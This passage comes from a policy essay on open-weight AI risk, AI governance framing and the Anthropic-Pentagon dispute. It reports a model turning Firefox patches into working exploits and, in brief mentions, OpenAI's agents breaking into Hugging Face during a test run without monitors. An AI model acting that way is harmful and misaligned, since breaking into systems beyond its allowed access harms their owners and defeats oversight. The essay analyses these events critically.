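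A recent case shows how the test works. Mozilla's programmers sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw in Firefox before users get the update. Anyone who reads the fix carefully can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next open model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

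1. **The threat.** A criminal attacks Firefox users through a flaw that Mozilla has fixed but that is still on their computers.
2. **The existing risk.** Skilled hackers could already do this by hand. Closed models could help them, but the developers of those models can watch for such requests and ban the people who make them.
3. **The existing defences.** Firefox updates itself, which limits how long each flaw stays useful.
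4. **The added risk.** GLM-5.3 can replace some of a rare specialist's work for $1,000, with nobody watching. This is strong evidence about the model's ability but doesn't show that criminals have used it this way.
5. **New defences.** Mozilla could deliver updates sooner or keep fixes private until they are ready. Organisations that are slower to install updates would stay exposed for longer.
6. **Uncertainty.** Six releases of one browser may not be typical, and an older open model might have managed the same attacks for a little more money.

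The release of GLM-5.3 probably added a real risk, though Mozilla can remove much of it by changing its schedule. This finding is more worrying than that of Kapoor and colleagues, who used automated hacking as an example in 2024 and found little evidence that open models made it worse.

The last step also reveals a weakness in the test. If regulators compare every model with the one released just before it, each may seem to add very little. For example, if each of ten releases let criminals break into 10% more companies than the last, together they would raise the number of companies broken into by about 160%. Regulators could avoid this problem by comparing what criminals can do with each new model to what they could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026.

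### How far behind open models are

Defenders who have access to the best closed models can prepare for attacks before open models make the same abilities available to everyone. How long they have depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking is larger. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for the leading open models that summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

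These figures probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests that developers couldn't see in advance. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. The figures also leave out closed models that companies use only internally.

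The gap in months between open and closed models can shrink while the gap in ability grows. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed in July that the model was about six months behind and remarked that "the months are denser now". AISI's estimates of the growth in hacking ability support this. When the length of task that models could complete was doubling every eight months, a gap of six to ten months meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open ones could. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a gap of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

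### Does the test still support openness?

It does for most models. Even Amodei, whose company sells only closed models, calls open ones without dangerous capabilities a public good.

The case is weaker for the few open models that are best at hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had held back from the public five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee, which relays this, concludes that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag doesn't necessarily contradict that, because its index covers many skills and the developer was describing only hacking. Within weeks of that report, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with an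 open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Defenders need capable models too, and no supplier can refuse them an open one, as Hugging Face found. But having the same model doesn't help both sides equally. If a power company needs nine months to replace a vulnerable control system and the gap is six months, it will be exposed for three, however good its own AI is. The imbalance could be much worse in biology, where Amodei worries that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years.

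In June, Uren (2026) applied the same reasoning to closed models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that restricting Mythos protects nobody if criminals can download something nearly as good. thezvi caricatures this argument as "genie is out of the bottle, so release the bigger genie". The argument would be right if open models matched closed ones, but they trail by several months, so the best closed models can still do things that no downloaded model can.

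So the test still supports publishing most models, but no longer a general presumption that developers may publish whatever they like. Somebody has to apply the test to the strongest models before release, because a bad result afterwards comes too late.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks when Moonshot announced it on 16 July, and it cost far less than comparable American models. Officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese models. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, dozens of companies signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

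The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. This is their best argument. Their comparison with open-source software is weaker, because programmers can find and correct errors by reading the code, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights.

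Anthropic didn't sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) says that companies' positions often follow from how they make money. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it has. Sacks wrote that leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. But OpenAI signed even though it also earns its money mainly from closed models, which complicates the financial explanation.

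Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wants to stop China from getting advanced chips and to prevent large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He doubts the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and says tests should settle the question.

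The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails its test. A developer can keep a closed model that fails in the laboratory or sell it with extra filters. Users can remove any filters from an open model, so a testing law with any force would effectively ban publishing one that fails. thezvi complains that many defenders of open weights want a law that stops catastrophes but never blocks an open release, which no law can do.

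American tests also have limited reach. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that US regulators can't directly control what a Chinese lab releases. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

### Dependence on Chinese models

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. According to data Uren cites, 60% of American usage in August on OpenRouter, a service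 that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

The chairs mainly compare the models with Huawei's cheap equipment, which spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They warn that models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. They also say that normal evaluations may miss dangerous behaviour. Uren finds this last warning vague, since any AI system might have problems that are hard to detect, and thinks the larger danger is that American developers fail to compete.

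Kimi also differs importantly from Huawei because Beijing can't switch off a copy that already runs in an American data centre. But it can withhold the next version. The chairs note that new licences already require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

Such a restriction would give Chinese officials a say in which future models foreigners can use. An American start-up that chose Kimi to avoid depending on Anthropic might then depend on the Chinese government for access to newer models.

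### Proposals between open and closed

Several proposals try to keep some benefits of openness without letting everyone download the strongest models at once.

With delayed release, a developer sells a model as a closed product and publishes the weights later. The marginal-risk test supports this for ordinary models. If a comparable Chinese model will be free to download in about three months, an American developer who waits four months adds little risk by publishing. Developers should wait longer to publish models that are unusually good at hacking, because Chinese models are further behind American ones in that skill. Even a long delay wouldn't be enough for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

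Trusted access gives approved users access to model capabilities that others don't have. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A scheme like this could have spared Hugging Face its search for a model that would read its logs. But the company decides who gets access. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer, especially to applicants the company dislikes.

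Public investment could make open models less dependent on what a few companies decide to publish. The House chairs want a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contracts. Public computing power would help universities and small firms that can download a large model but can't run it. But if ministers decided who could use the machines, they could use access to reward friends.

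In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez propose public-interest institutions as an alternative to trusting a few companies or publishing everything. These institutions would do frontier research themselves, train independent experts and share knowledge without always publishing weights. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in exchange for disclosing how the invention works, and with medicine, where a company's word is not enough to get a drug approved. Governments, companies and philanthropists would fund the institutions permanently, because the cost of training pushed earlier idealistic labs into seeking profits.

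The essay is right that outside evaluators depend on the companies for access and that legislators need advisers who understand how to train a frontier model. But an institution funded partly by AI companies would need strong protection from them, and the essay leaves open who would decide which knowledge is safe to share. It also assumes that regulators would stop anyone from releasing a frontier model with open weights, but no American regulator could have prevented Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 a month later.

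Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests instead requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before it can enter the American market. This would give Moonshot a commercial reason to take more care and would keep untested models out of hospitals and banks, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one. A legislator who supports such a law should therefore also vote for funding in the budget, separate from her AI bill, to help hospitals and power companies repair their systems faster.

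## Authoritarianism versus liberty as a way of framing AI policy

The Republican chairs of the two House committees see a Chinese open-weight model as a security risk from an authoritarian state. A start-up that runs the same model may see it as protection against Anthropic, and an opposition newspaper may see it as protection against its own government. All three want to be free of someone with too much power over AI, but they disagree about who that is.

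In a widely used 1993 definition, the political scientist Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A frame doesn't have to contain anything false. Suppose a city's new software stops a hundred fraudulent welfare claims a year and also a hundred honest ones. The mayor can truthfully say that she is protecting taxpayers, and her opponent can just as truthfully say that she is taking food from children. People who hear only the mayor will want more software, while those who hear only her opponent will want a better appeals office.

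Describing AI policy as a contest between authoritarianism and liberty includes every element of Entman's definition of framing. It gives a problem (domination), a cause (an authoritarian with AI), a moral judgment (domination is wrong) and a remedy (keeping AI from the authoritarian or strengthening those who can resist). But the authoritarian could be a rival state, one's own government or an AI company, and these require very different remedies.

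### A rival state

The fullest case for fearing a rival state comes from Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He starts from the same fact as Forethought's report on coups, that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders and people sometimes refuse. He worries most about four uses of AI:

- swarms of armed drones that could defeat any army or follow every citizen
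- surveillance that reads a whole country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly
- propaganda from AI agents that know someone for years and gradually shape all of their opinions
- strategic advice on how to gain power, from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck"

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries that host large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

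Amodei's first recommendation is not to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He also wants to supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democracies, and to build an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for such remedies than for its warnings. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay by Amodei, adds a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

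He argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with much better AI, because it could find enemy submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also argues that even if a balance of power stopped countries from conquering one another, each government could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

Amodei compares a three-year lead in AI to an army of Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. But in December the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best closed ones. Amodei can reply that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that a small lead could become a large one once AI builds better AI. This is a reasonable argument for chip controls, but it depends on a forecast about automated research.

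Being authoritarian is also different from being dangerous to other countries. "Authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and Amodei accepts that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression in China. Other countries need to know whether a government will attack or coerce them. Some democracies have started wars, while some dictators have oppressed only their own people. If one country gained a large enough lead in AI to dominate the rest, its neighbours would have reason to worry whatever its system of government.

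American officials have instead used the same rivalry to argue for lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose the race to China without it. In a submission to the government, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

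Abiri objects that such language turns ordinary choices about regulation into questions of national survival and makes opposing safety rules look like a patriotic duty. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that every month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Few people would defend putting speed above safety in every case if the policy were stated that plainly.

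He argues that the policy fails even for someone who cares only about national security, because it depends on three false assumptions:

1. **A lead will last.** Abiri cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
2. **Regulation slows innovation a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and carmakers may be a poor guide to AI companies.
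3. **Moving faster makes a country safer.** He thinks it does the reverse, by spreading tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and by encouraging countries to deploy systems they can't control.

The first reply would fail if automated research made short leads decisive, as Amodei expects. The third is stronger because some safety rules also protect a lead. Suppose an American company is three months ahead, with a 50% chance that Chinese spies will steal its model and erase the lead. Its expected lead is 1.5 months. A security rule that delayed the company by a month but cut the chance of theft to 10% would raise the expected lead to 1.8 months, so a senator who wants to beat China should vote for it.

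Fear of China doesn't have to lead to deregulation. Amodei, for example, regards keeping the Communist Party from leading in AI as an "existential imperative", but he still wants the American government to be able to block American models.

### One's own government

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026) that AI companies which ask for regulation are building a weapon for a future authoritarian to use against them. He says terms in safety proposals, such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", are so vague that a leader who wanted power could redefine them. If a model refused to compile a list of protesters, for example, an official could say that it disobeyed the government because of its own sense of right and wrong, call this an autonomy risk and ban the model.

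Patel's evidence is that officials had already threatened Anthropic with two laws written for other purposes. One was a 2018 measure to keep companies such as Huawei out of military hardware, and the other was the 1950 Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote with Korean War steel mills in mind. So he thinks Anthropic was naive to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

Better drafting could solve part of this problem. Amodei's more recent proposal would let the government block a model only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes the others worse. It also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But "loss of control" is the sort of category that worries Patel. The Senate bill that Stix and colleagues criticised defines the term to include any system that operates beyond its intended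 scope, and an angry official could easily argue that a model that refuses an order has done so. A good definition would state that refusing a request is not a loss of control.

People who fear their own government disagree about AI laws. Those who fear how it will regulate AI want fewer laws, while those who fear how the police and the army will use AI want more. Amodei gives an example of why existing law may be inadequate. In the United States, it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation on every street corner. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

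He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons domestically and stopping agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around privacy protections. He would also give anyone facing a government lawsuit or penalty a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. All three measures would limit officials' power and require legislation.

*From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, provides the best evidence that democracies need such limits. It compares six AI systems, tracing each through ten stages from the original idea to current use, and draws on audits, procurement notices, official statements and investigative reporting.

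| System | Where | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads licence plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches, and informal sharing let federal agents get around state laws |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects in crowds | Officers had wide discretion, and no specific law governed the technology |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detects welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
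| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommends military targets | About 10% of identifications were wrong, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Identifies supposed security threats | Officials used it to target Uyghurs for mass detention |
| Sfera | Moscow | Facial recognition for metro payments | Police used it to detain protesters, some of them before planned holidays |

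The Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender and says that its analysts check targets against international law.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but they found no clear pattern. Weak oversight, sweeping data collection and safeguards that users ignored appeared in both. The clearest example of how a harmless purpose can change is Sfera, which Moscow introduced as a modern way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests.

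The comparison doesn't show that democracies and autocracies are equally dangerous. The researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work, so they didn't measure the effects of courts, newspapers and elections. They also studied only six systems, chosen partly because documents were available, which is too few to represent whole types of government. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six, in Amsterdam, after audits found bias, while no comparable audit stopped mass detention in Xinjiang.

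Still, a legislator who thinks only about the Chinese government could easily overlook the surveillance cameras in her own district. A law on frontier models wouldn't cover them, because none of the six systems depends on a frontier model. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras collected the data, but fairly simple rules determined whom to detain.

### The AI companies

Others see executives as the likely authoritarians. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the armed forces. He argued that even a term such as "do not target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If a supplier has a say in those decisions, voters can't remove the person who makes them.

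Critics extend this argument to safety advocates in general. If powerful AI is as dangerous as the advocates believe, somebody must decide who can use it, and the companies that warn most loudly often expect to be among the gatekeepers. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, which is also the basis of the cartel charge. But the argument about gatekeepers applies even if the companies are sincere, because an unelected executive who decides which requests an AI will refuse has a great deal of power over the hundred million people who use it.

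Amodei concedes much of this. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to list AI companies as a threat, but does so because they control large data centres, know best how to use their models and could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of people. He compares the danger to that posed by the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. But companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so building the tools of an autocracy would often be illegal for them or at least look very suspicious.

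He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda. He also wants them to divide power internally, as Anthropic does with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. These measures are worthwhile, but someone who distrusts AI companies is unlikely to accept a company's promise as the main safeguard.

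Fear of executives' power supports two opposite remedies. Zuckerberg wants broad access to AI so that no company can control who uses it, while Sanders wants the public to own part of the companies. A legislator who concludes that executives have too much power still has to decide whether to give it to everyone or to the state.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute brought all three fears into conflict. Anthropic had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company insisted that its Claude models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei accepted that the military should make operational decisions but refused to drop the restrictions.

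Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes how, in February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically kept that label for foreign adversaries. The label also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the government did more than find another supplier.

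Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also saw a contradiction in the Pentagon's case. Days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make it hand over its technology, which would make little sense if the Pentagon suspected the company of sabotage.

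In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label by two votes to one. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law is about what a supplier does, not why, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges found that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court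 has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Someone who mainly fears the American government should side with Anthropic, since officials used a security law against a company that objected to surveillance, while someone more afraid of AI companies should side with the Pentagon, as Luckey did. A think tank close to Trump used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI against the company in court (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

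Fear of China supports both sides. An army that can't use its best AI for every lawful purpose may be weaker against China. But Amodei's rule for competing with autocracies is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like autocracies, and he counts mass surveillance at home among the exceptions. The rule helps less with autonomous weapons, because he thinks democracies may need them. His main fear about these weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, which could happen in a democracy too. He has also argued, as NDTV Profit reports, that current AI isn't reliable enough for such weapons. That worry is about accidents and has little to do with the contest between authoritarianism and liberty.

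Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, thinks the dispute became confused because people reduced it to whether the government should have more or less control over AI. Andreessen, for example, accused safety advocates of hypocrisy for wanting government control and then opposing it. Wiblin replies that someone can want a fire chief to be able to close streets and still object when he closes them to collect bribes.

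The analogy works well against the charge of hypocrisy but doesn't fully answer Luckey. If the military needs a supplier that sets no conditions, he has a good argument for ending the contract, but he would need a different one for punishing the supplier. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another company, so the serious question was about the punishment, and slogans about democracy made that harder to see. Both sides could appeal to democracy. In a poll that Wiblin cites, Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants.

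The appeals court's reasoning also matters for preventing coups. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges cited the model's reported refusals of government requests, even though Anthropic later resolved those problems. If refusals count as evidence that a supplier is a risk, companies will have a reason to sell the armed forces models that refuse nothing. Forethought instead recommends military AI that refuses illegal orders.

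Congress could settle much of this by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Suppliers and the Pentagon would then have to follow the same public rules, set by Congress rather than by Amodei or Hegseth.

### The narrow corridor

A free country needs a state that can defend it and a society that can restrain the state. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the range in which both are strong enough to check each other. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that advanced AI could push a country out of this corridor, toward either a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

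Suppose a country stays in the corridor as long as neither the state nor society is more than twice as strong as the other, and the state starts at a strength of 10 and society at 8. If AI raises the state to 30 but society only to 12, the country falls into despotism. If AI raises society to 30 but the state only to 12, the state can no longer enforce its laws. If both triple, to 30 and 24, the country stays free. The outcome depends on whether the two grow together, so slowing AI is only one way to stay in the corridor.

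Bullock and colleagues identify three channels through which AI could change this balance.

The first is the automation of officials' individual decisions. A food inspector uses judgement when deciding whether to close a restaurant. An AI could make such decisions faster and more consistently, which would strengthen an honest state. But replacing the inspector would also remove someone who might object to an unfair order, like the staff whom the interior minister replaced with agents.

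The structure of agencies could change too. When software handles whole categories of cases, power moves from the many officials who used to handle them to the few people who design the software. If a company supplies the software, some of that power moves from the government to the company.

AI could also change how citizens tell governments what they want. Someone who has never written to an agency could use AI to write a clear, well-argued objection to a new road. But a lobbyist could use it to produce a million fake objections, and officials who can't tell the real ones from the fakes may stop reading any of them.

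Better technology doesn't necessarily make a state effective. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the department had no clear process for acting on the findings, so its responses were late and inconsistent. A gang that uses AI to create fake companies doesn't face these administrative delays. If public agencies adopt AI slowly and criminals adopt it quickly, the state could lose power even if no one passes a law to weaken it.

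The paper recommends privacy-protecting technology, human oversight within agencies, new ways for citizens to participate and rules that can adapt. Its framing improves on a simple contest between authoritarianism and liberty mainly by treating a weak state as a danger to freedom too. If a regulator can't stop a gang from emptying people's bank accounts, those people aren't very free. Someone who thinks only about government abuse might miss this and count every new power for the regulator as a loss of liberty.

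The corridor idea defines "society" too broadly. Voters, Anthropic and a hacking gang are all outside the state, and strengthening one of them may hurt the others. Legislators also can't use the theory to determine where their country is now. Two of them could accept it and still vote differently, because one thinks the government is already too strong and the other thinks it can barely enforce its laws.

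### One testing law, described in three ways

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing shows how much it matters who is treated as the authoritarian. He models it on aircraft regulation. Outside testers would examine models above a certain level of computing power for the four kinds of risk, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that posed an unacceptable danger. Suppose Congress passes this law, testers find that a new American model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus, and the agency blocks its release for ten weeks.

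| Supposed authoritarian | How a critic might describe the block | Options that appear | Options that vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ten weeks for Beijing to catch up | Faster tests, exemptions for military use, common standards among allies, chip controls | Joint testing with China, a long block on the country's best model |
| One's own government | An official decides which AI citizens can use | Narrow definitions, review by a court, an expiry date, published results | Emergency powers, discretion to deal with a danger that the law didn't foresee |
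| AI companies | A rule the largest companies can survive and their rivals can't | Independent testers, exemptions for small firms, tests of models used only internally | Reliance on companies' own tests, agreements among companies to slow down |

Framing AI policy as authoritarianism versus liberty brings several good options to mind. People who fear official abuse think of court review, and those who fear executives ask who pays the testers. But the framing also hides other options. A virus that spreads from Chicago to Shanghai is a reason for the United States and China to share test methods, but a legislator who has described the law as a weapon against China will find that hard to propose.

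A small calculation shows how a frame can change a vote without changing anyone's beliefs about the facts. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum, in which a person judges something on several considerations and gives each a weight. Suppose the legislator scores the testing law from −3 to +3 on five considerations:

| Consideration | Score |
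|---|---|
| Competition with China | −1 |
| Protection from her own government | −2 |
| Checks on AI companies | +2 |
| Preventing accidents | +3 |
| Wages and jobs | 0 |

If she gives all five equal weight, the law scores +0.4 and she votes for it. Changing the weights can change her vote even if she still expects the law to have the same effects. If a speech about China leads her to put 60% of the weight on that competition and 10% on each of the others, the score falls to −0.3. If she instead puts the 60% on protection from her own government, the score is −0.8, and if she puts it on checks on AI companies, the score is +1.2.

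Unequal weights can still be rational, and she might have excellent reasons to put 60% on China. But calling a government authoritarian doesn't justify that number, so she needs a separate argument for it.

### Accidents and wages

Preventing accidents gets only 10% of the weight in all three of those speeches, though it is what the law does best. Accidents fit badly into a debate about authoritarianism. Nobody was trying to dominate anyone when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company ran without its usual monitors. Asking whether China, Washington or OpenAI was the authoritarian wouldn't have drawn anyone's attention to the missing monitors.

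Politics can contribute to an accident, for example when a company skips tests because it fears a rival. But someone still has to find the technical fault, which would be just as dangerous in a free country. A rule that requires companies to monitor internal tests does little to restrict liberty or to stop a dictator, so it is easy to leave out of a speech about liberty or dictatorship.

Wages are even harder to fit into this framing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. But the chapter on autocracy, which discusses drones at length, doesn't cover unemployment. He turns to the economy only after three kinds of security risk, as the question that comes next if people set those risks aside or solve them.

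Populists extend this framing to work by calling technology executives oligarchs. This fits the worry that workers will lose their leverage, and it supports public ownership and competition laws. It is less useful for helping the graduates whom the accounting firm no longer hires, because the firm's partners aren't oligarchs and breaking up Anthropic wouldn't make them hire thirty trainees again. Those graduates may need subsidised apprenticeships or help with the rent, and a legislator can vote for both without deciding who threatens liberty.

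## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from the others

Many critics of AI safety advocates think that talk of extinction leaves less attention for the harm AI is doing now, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale when a politician gives a speech about tyranny and unintentionally leaves out the graduates who can't find work.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in theory be complementary. They mainly object to multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. The result is so large that no biased hiring system or wrongly refused benefit can outweigh it, so anyone who reasons this way will always put extinction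 first, however much evidence there is of present harms.

This is a good objection to giving extinction absolute precedence. But extinction is worth worrying about even if we don't count trillions of future people, since a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies. If AI stays controllable, the companies keep making profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, warning about extinction makes them look responsible and helps them avoid questions about the harm they do now. This motive may explain some of the warnings, but it doesn't fit the proposed remedies very well, because a law that lets a regulator block a finished model threatens a company's profits long before any catastrophe.

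### Who might be distracted

Attention to one AI risk could distract the public, the press, funders or legislators from the others, and evidence about one group is weak evidence about another. Researchers can use experiments to test whether the public is distracted. For the press, they would have to count stories about each kind of harm over several years. Coverage of one risk could plausibly crowd out coverage of another, because a front page has a fixed size and a newspaper may have only one reporter who understands AI.

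Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This took money from work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities, so the money might have bought malaria nets instead. Other work on AI also continues to attract funding. In October 2025, ten philanthropies, including MacArthur, Omidyar and Mozilla, launched a $500 million fund for AI "shaped by and for people", according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Both causes can raise a lot of money, though the two sums may cover different periods and so can't be used to tell which cause is getting more.

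Legislators are the most worrying case, because their time is scarce. Loi and colleagues describe a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a technology specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show which bills the senators would have written without the fellow. Civil society groups at the UK's AI Safety Summit had a similar worry about the agenda and urged governments to give priority to well-established harms (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*).

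It also matters whether critics measure attention in hours or as a share of the time spent on AI. Suppose a senator's staff spend ten hours a week on AI, two on catastrophe and eight on present harms. After a frightening incident, they spend twenty hours, split equally. The share spent on present harms falls from 80% to 50%, but the hours rise from eight to ten. If the staff could spend only ten hours on AI, an equal split would cut the time for present harms from eight hours to five. So the distraction hypothesis depends on whether the extra time for catastrophe comes from other AI problems or from unrelated issues such as farm subsidies.

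### What people thought after reading five headlines

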